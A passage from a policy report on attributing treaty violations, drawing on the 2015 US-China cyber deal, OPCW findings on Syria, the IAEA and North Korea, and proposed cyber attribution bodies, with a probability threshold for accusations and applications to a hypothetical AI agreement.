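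At least the two sides agreed on what they had promised. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a similar line, which covers the misappropriation of intellectual property by any means, not only by hacking.

The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Either government could still hack the other's defence ministry, or even a private company if it wanted the files for its army. To prove a violation, an accuser had to show that a government had stolen business secrets or knowingly supported the theft, and that it had done so to help companies compete.

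The best public data on whether China kept its promise came from the security company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye found that these groups had broken into 262 networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them American. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping the promise.

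The trouble with crediting the promise is that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. There are several other explanations.

| Explanation for the fall | How well it fits FireEye's data |
|---|---|
| Xi's promise of September 2015 | Poorly on its own, because the fall had already begun |
| American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 | Well, because the fall began within weeks of the indictment |
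| Xi's reorganisation of the military and his campaign against officials who used state resources for themselves | Fairly well, and it could explain why some groups stopped while others carried on |
| Hackers who had learned to hide better | Partly, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected |

FireEye attributed the drop to American pressure, public exposure and Xi's reforms. Better hiding by the hackers can hardly explain all of it, because FireEye's chance of detecting an intrusion would have had to fall by a factor of at least 14 in two years. The hackers very probably did break into fewer networks. The promise may have helped to keep the numbers low after 2015, but nobody can tell from this data what would have happened without it.

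FireEye also listed ten cases in which suspected Chinese groups had broken into companies' networks since the autumn of 2015. It did not report seeing business files leave any of these networks during that period, though in two cases the hackers had begun packing files up. One set of files concerned navigation software, and the other technology used in American military projects. FireEye pointed out that navigation technology can serve an army or a manufacturer, so investigators can't be sure why hackers wanted it unless they learn who used it afterwards. It also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups to the same degree.

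An accuser can therefore identify the thief and still fail to prove a violation. Suppose Astria is 95% sure that Boravia's government stole some navigation software, but thinks the government was equally likely to want it for a company or for the navy. The probability that Boravia broke a promise like the 2015 one is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%.

American prosecutors had the opposite difficulty in November 2017, when they charged three men from a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Trimble and Moody's Analytics. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes the allegation that they did it "for the purpose of commercial advantage and private financial gain". The prosecutors alleged a motive, but they did not accuse the Chinese government of anything in the indictment.

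A year later the United States did accuse China. Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, said on 8 November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, according to C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018). The South China Morning Post reported that Joyce also said it was "not black and white" whether China had met the agreement, and that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. One explanation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, is that Beijing had never meant to stop stealing and had only wanted to avoid getting caught.

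In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two more men, alleging this time that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain and other allies supported the accusation, and China denied it. The 2015 text named nobody who could judge a violation and didn't specify what evidence would count or what would follow from a breach, so the United States and China had no way to settle the matter and each relied on its own investigators.

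An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by banning the theft of model files regardless of the thief's purpose. Armies and companies can both use a leading AI model, so proving why someone stole it would be at least as hard as it was for navigation software. But governments would have to give up a kind of spying that many of them probably value.

### The OPCW's findings on Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning these weapons, but for years it lacked the authority to name violators. Its inspectors in Syria could establish only that someone had used a chemical weapon. From 2015, a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations named those responsible for several attacks, and in October 2017 it blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked the renewal of the team's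 mandate in the Security Council that autumn.

Britain then proposed that the OPCW take over the job, because no state has a veto there. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, argued in a speech that this required no change to the treaty (quoted in Shany and Schmitt, *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, 2020). On 27 June 2018 the members approved the plan by 82 votes to 24. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which started work a year later.

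The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is often used in United Nations inquiries and is well below the standard for a criminal conviction. The team reported facts, and the member states decided what to do about them. It was not a court and could not formally rule that Syria had broken the treaty.

Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 that affected at least 106 people. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March and a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on 25 March. It thought senior commanders must have ordered such attacks, but could not establish the exact chain of command.

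The team used interviews, bomb fragments, satellite images and chemical samples. Chemists also compared the sarin with an ingredient from the stockpile that Syria had declared and given up a few years before, and found that the impurities matched. Syria's declaration had therefore given the investigators a reference sample. Declaring AI models or chips could help future investigators in the same way, for instance if inspectors have a record to compare with a stolen model.

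Syria called the conclusions fabricated and complained that they came from its armed opponents. Russia argued that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, and that only the Security Council could do so. It also objected that the team had never visited the sites and had relied on samples collected by others. The objection about samples has some merit, since OPCW inspectors normally prefer to take samples themselves and guard them until they reach the laboratory. But Syria's government had recaptured Ltamenah in 2019, and it refused to cooperate with the team.

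The OPCW's members could act on the report without Syria or Russia being convinced by it. In April 2021 they voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's vote and some of its other rights in the organisation. The penalty was mild, came four years after the attacks, and did not make the Syrian government confess. But the OPCW had never imposed it before, and dozens of countries that could not have investigated Ltamenah themselves acted on the team's work.

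An independent finding matters less to close allies. In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to test the poison, although British scientists had already identified it. Shany and Schmitt infer that Britain wanted credibility rather than technical help. Yet some 20 of its partners had started to expel more than 100 Russian diplomats before the OPCW finished its report. They had trusted Britain's word and whatever intelligence it showed them. The OPCW confirmed only what the poison was and left Britain to determine who had used it.

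### North Korea and the two undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to deal with secret evidence more directly. In 1992, North Korea let the agency's inspectors in for the first time and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. The inspectors took samples at the plant and worked out from the age of the traces that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, starting in 1989. It therefore probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

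American satellites had meanwhile photographed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like nuclear waste stores. North Korea had declared neither site and seemed to have disguised both with earth and trees. Samples of the waste could have shown roughly how much plutonium North Korea had made.

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites, which the agency had never before demanded of an unwilling state. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and accused the agency of using intelligence that a hostile country had made up. Later that month American officials showed the satellite pictures to a closed meeting of the agency's board, which represents several dozen member states. The board gave North Korea a month to comply. In March North Korea announced that it would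 leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

The United States did not have to publish its satellite pictures or rely on them alone to persuade the board. The inspectors' own samples also contradicted North Korea's declaration, and a member that suspected the Americans of faking the pictures still had to explain those samples. Swabs from a plutonium plant and photographs from space are very unlikely to share the same error, so together they were much stronger evidence than either was alone.

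The refusal proved that North Korea was breaking its promise to admit inspectors, but not what was in the two sites, since a government that secretive might also have refused to open an ordinary military building. It also didn't prove that North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb. The CIA thought it might have enough for one or two, but its estimate had a wide margin of error.

Even the proven breach had limited consequences. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme but could delay the inspection for years, and the inspection never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The test doesn't show what North Korea was hiding in 1993, because it had separated more plutonium in the meantime.

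### Proposals for a cyber attribution body

No team like the OPCW's exists for cyber operations, though several organisations have proposed one. The table compares the three best-known plans and lists the main objections, most of which Shany and Schmitt heard at workshops with officials and experts.

| Proposal | Who would investigate | What would happen to the findings | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
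| Atlantic Council, 2014 | A council of states, sometimes with help from companies | The council could suggest ways to calm the dispute, or refer it to a court or political body | Members could vote for their friends |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments and companies | Most would stay private | States may not want to share the job with companies, and some distrusted Microsoft's motives |
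| RAND, 2017 | Experts from companies, universities and research groups, with no government members | All would be public, and others would decide on any punishment | States would have little influence over it |

RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) for Microsoft but disagreed with Microsoft about including governments in the investigating body. The study argues that governments would steer investigators away from their own operations, shape the findings to suit themselves and refuse to publish the evidence. It therefore proposes a body of 20 to 40 independent experts, with no diplomats.

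A case would begin when a victim asked for help and opened its network to the investigators. The experts could decline the case. Davis and colleagues suggest letting a minority of them accept one, as four of the nine justices can at the US Supreme Court. A team, usually of fewer than ten people, would do most of the technical work, and the other members would check it for mistakes. Interested parties could respond before publication. If the experts disagreed, they would publish majority and minority opinions.

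The list of possible members includes the American companies Microsoft and CrowdStrike, Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei. A finding against Russia or China would be very persuasive if that country's own companies signed it, because they would have strong reasons not to, though those reasons might also keep them from ever signing. Davis and colleagues hope that a diverse membership would stop any government from controlling the result through its companies. Such a membership is harder to imagine now than it was in 2017, because the United States has since banned sales of Kaspersky's software.

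The bigger weakness is access to evidence. In the Heron case, evidence of the payment for the servers raised the probability of guilt from 27% to 79%, but RAND's experts would often have no such evidence. Davis and colleagues accept that some attacks can't be solved without government intelligence. They want the experts to say so openly, and would let a government volunteer what it knows. But if the experts rely on material they can't publish, readers have to trust them much as they would have had to trust the government.

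Secret intelligence could instead guide the search, as it did in North Korea. A government could tell the experts which rented server to examine without explaining how it knew. The experts could then ask the country hosting the server to preserve and copy it. This would work well in a friendly country. But if the server were in Boravia, the experts would have no right to it, because RAND's consortium would not be based on a treaty that bound Boravia.

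### Why states have resisted

Shany and Schmitt concluded in 2020 that the states with the strongest cyber capabilities had little interest in an independent body to attribute cyber operations. These states can usually identify attackers by themselves or with allies, and they have their own means of retaliating. Some also prefer the law to stay vague because they fear that clearer rules would restrain only the governments that obey them. The states best able to investigate attacks are also among those that hack the most, so an independent body could name them too.

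The two lawyers still think the idea is viable for a narrower group of users. Smaller states often can't investigate a serious attack or get others to act on it. A state that wants many countries to join its accusation would gain from outside confirmation. So would the European Union when it imposes cyber sanctions, because the people it sanctions can challenge the evidence in court. But small states have no intelligence to contribute, so a body made up mainly of the states likely to use it would be short of evidence. *International Accountability Mechanisms* (Kenny, 2020), a summary of one of the workshops, warns that without key states an intergovernmental body might become the face of Western political accusations.

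Others doubt that the world needs a new institution to attribute cyberattacks. Eichensehr points out in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that companies and researchers already name state hackers, often faster and in more detail than governments do, while a new institution would take a long time to set up. This is a good argument if the goal is to warn possible victims quickly, but it is weaker for a treaty, because Boravia's friends can dismiss a report by an American security company as easily as one by the American government.

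A more modest idea is to agree on standards of evidence without creating a body to apply them. Siebens and Pytlak (2025) recommend this in *Beyond Denial*, another project supported by Microsoft. Governments have made little progress. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) reports that officials and experts in Geneva this May were still discussing whether common standards would be feasible and useful.

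An AI agreement would remove one of these obstacles, the lack of a treaty. Davis and colleagues designed their body to work without one because they saw little chance of a treaty on cyber operations. States could include in an AI agreement a duty to preserve records and answer investigators' questions. The United States and China might still refuse such a duty, since even the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves each to check the other for itself.

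### How sure a government should be before it accuses

How much evidence is enough depends on what a government plans to do with it. Let B be the benefit of accusing a guilty state and C the cost of accusing an innocent one, both compared with saying nothing. If p is the probability of guilt, an accusation does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

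If a false accusation would harm Astria three times as much as a correct one would help it, the threshold is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. Nobody can measure B and C precisely, but the rule shows how much the threshold depends on the stakes. The table's figures for harm are invented.

| What Astria might do | Cost if Boravia is innocent, compared with the benefit if it is guilty | How sure Astria should be |
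|---|---|---|
| Ask privately for an explanation | One-nineteenth | 5% |
| Request an inspection | One-fifth | 17% |
| Accuse Boravia publicly | Three times | 75% |
| Retaliate or leave the agreement | Nineteen times | 95% |

The sliding scale of proof that many lawyers favour follows similar reasoning. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain also alleged that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay the mines. Kenny notes that Britain's evidence did not reach the degree of certainty the court required for so grave a charge, so Britain won only on the lesser one. An accuser with moderate evidence may likewise do better to allege that Boravia failed to control a hacking firm than to allege that its ministry ordered the hack.

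The threshold for requesting an inspection is low because Astria doesn't have to accuse anybody until it has seen the result. For example, Astria might suspect that Boravia has a secret data centre. As before, a correct accusation has a benefit of 1 and a false one does harm of 3. If Boravia is guilty, inspectors would find the site 80% of the time, so the request has an average benefit of 0.8. If Boravia is innocent, the request does harm of 0.1 by creating ill will. There is also a 2% chance that the inspectors wrongly report a violation and Astria makes a false accusation, which adds 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 and brings the average harm to 0.16. Requesting an inspection is therefore worthwhile if the probability that Boravia is guilty is above 0.16/(0.8 + 0.16), or about 17%.

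If Astria starts 30% sure, accusing Boravia would be reckless, but asking for a visit would be sensible. A positive finding would raise the probability to about 94%, above the 75% Astria needs. If the inspectors found nothing, the probability would fall to about 8%, and Astria could drop the matter without having publicly accused Boravia.

Boravia may refuse, as North Korea did. Suppose a guilty Boravia would refuse 60% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse 20% of the time to protect military secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt from 30% to only 56%, so Astria still shouldn't announce that Boravia has a secret data centre. But if the agreement obliges Boravia to admit inspectors, Astria can accuse it of refusing them, which other states can confirm without secret intelligence. The IAEA's board did the same with North Korea in 1993.

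An inspection request has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. It warns a guilty state, which may move the chips or destroy records, and it may reveal how the accuser found the site. Astria could also use requests to harass Boravia or to look around its military bases. A limit on the number of inspections helps discourage such misuse, because a state that wastes its requests will have none left when it needs them.

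The nearest equivalent for a cyber operation is to ask the suspected state to preserve a server and hand over its logs, as the 2015 deal more or less allowed. Boravia could edit the logs first, so logs with no sign of the operation would prove much less than an empty warehouse. Still, asking takes little effort, and an innocent government may find a contractor or a foreign intruder it didn't know about.

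This rule also helps explain why allies and neutral states respond differently to the same accusation. Suppose Astria's intelligence makes it 80% sure that Boravia is hiding a data centre, which is above Astria's threshold of 75%. Doria buys most of its gas from Boravia and would lose nine times as much from a false accusation as it would gain from a correct one, so it needs to be 90% sure. Without access to Astria's file, it is probably less than 80% sure. If the inspectors find the site and show every member the same photographs of the chips, Doria has much less reason to hold back.
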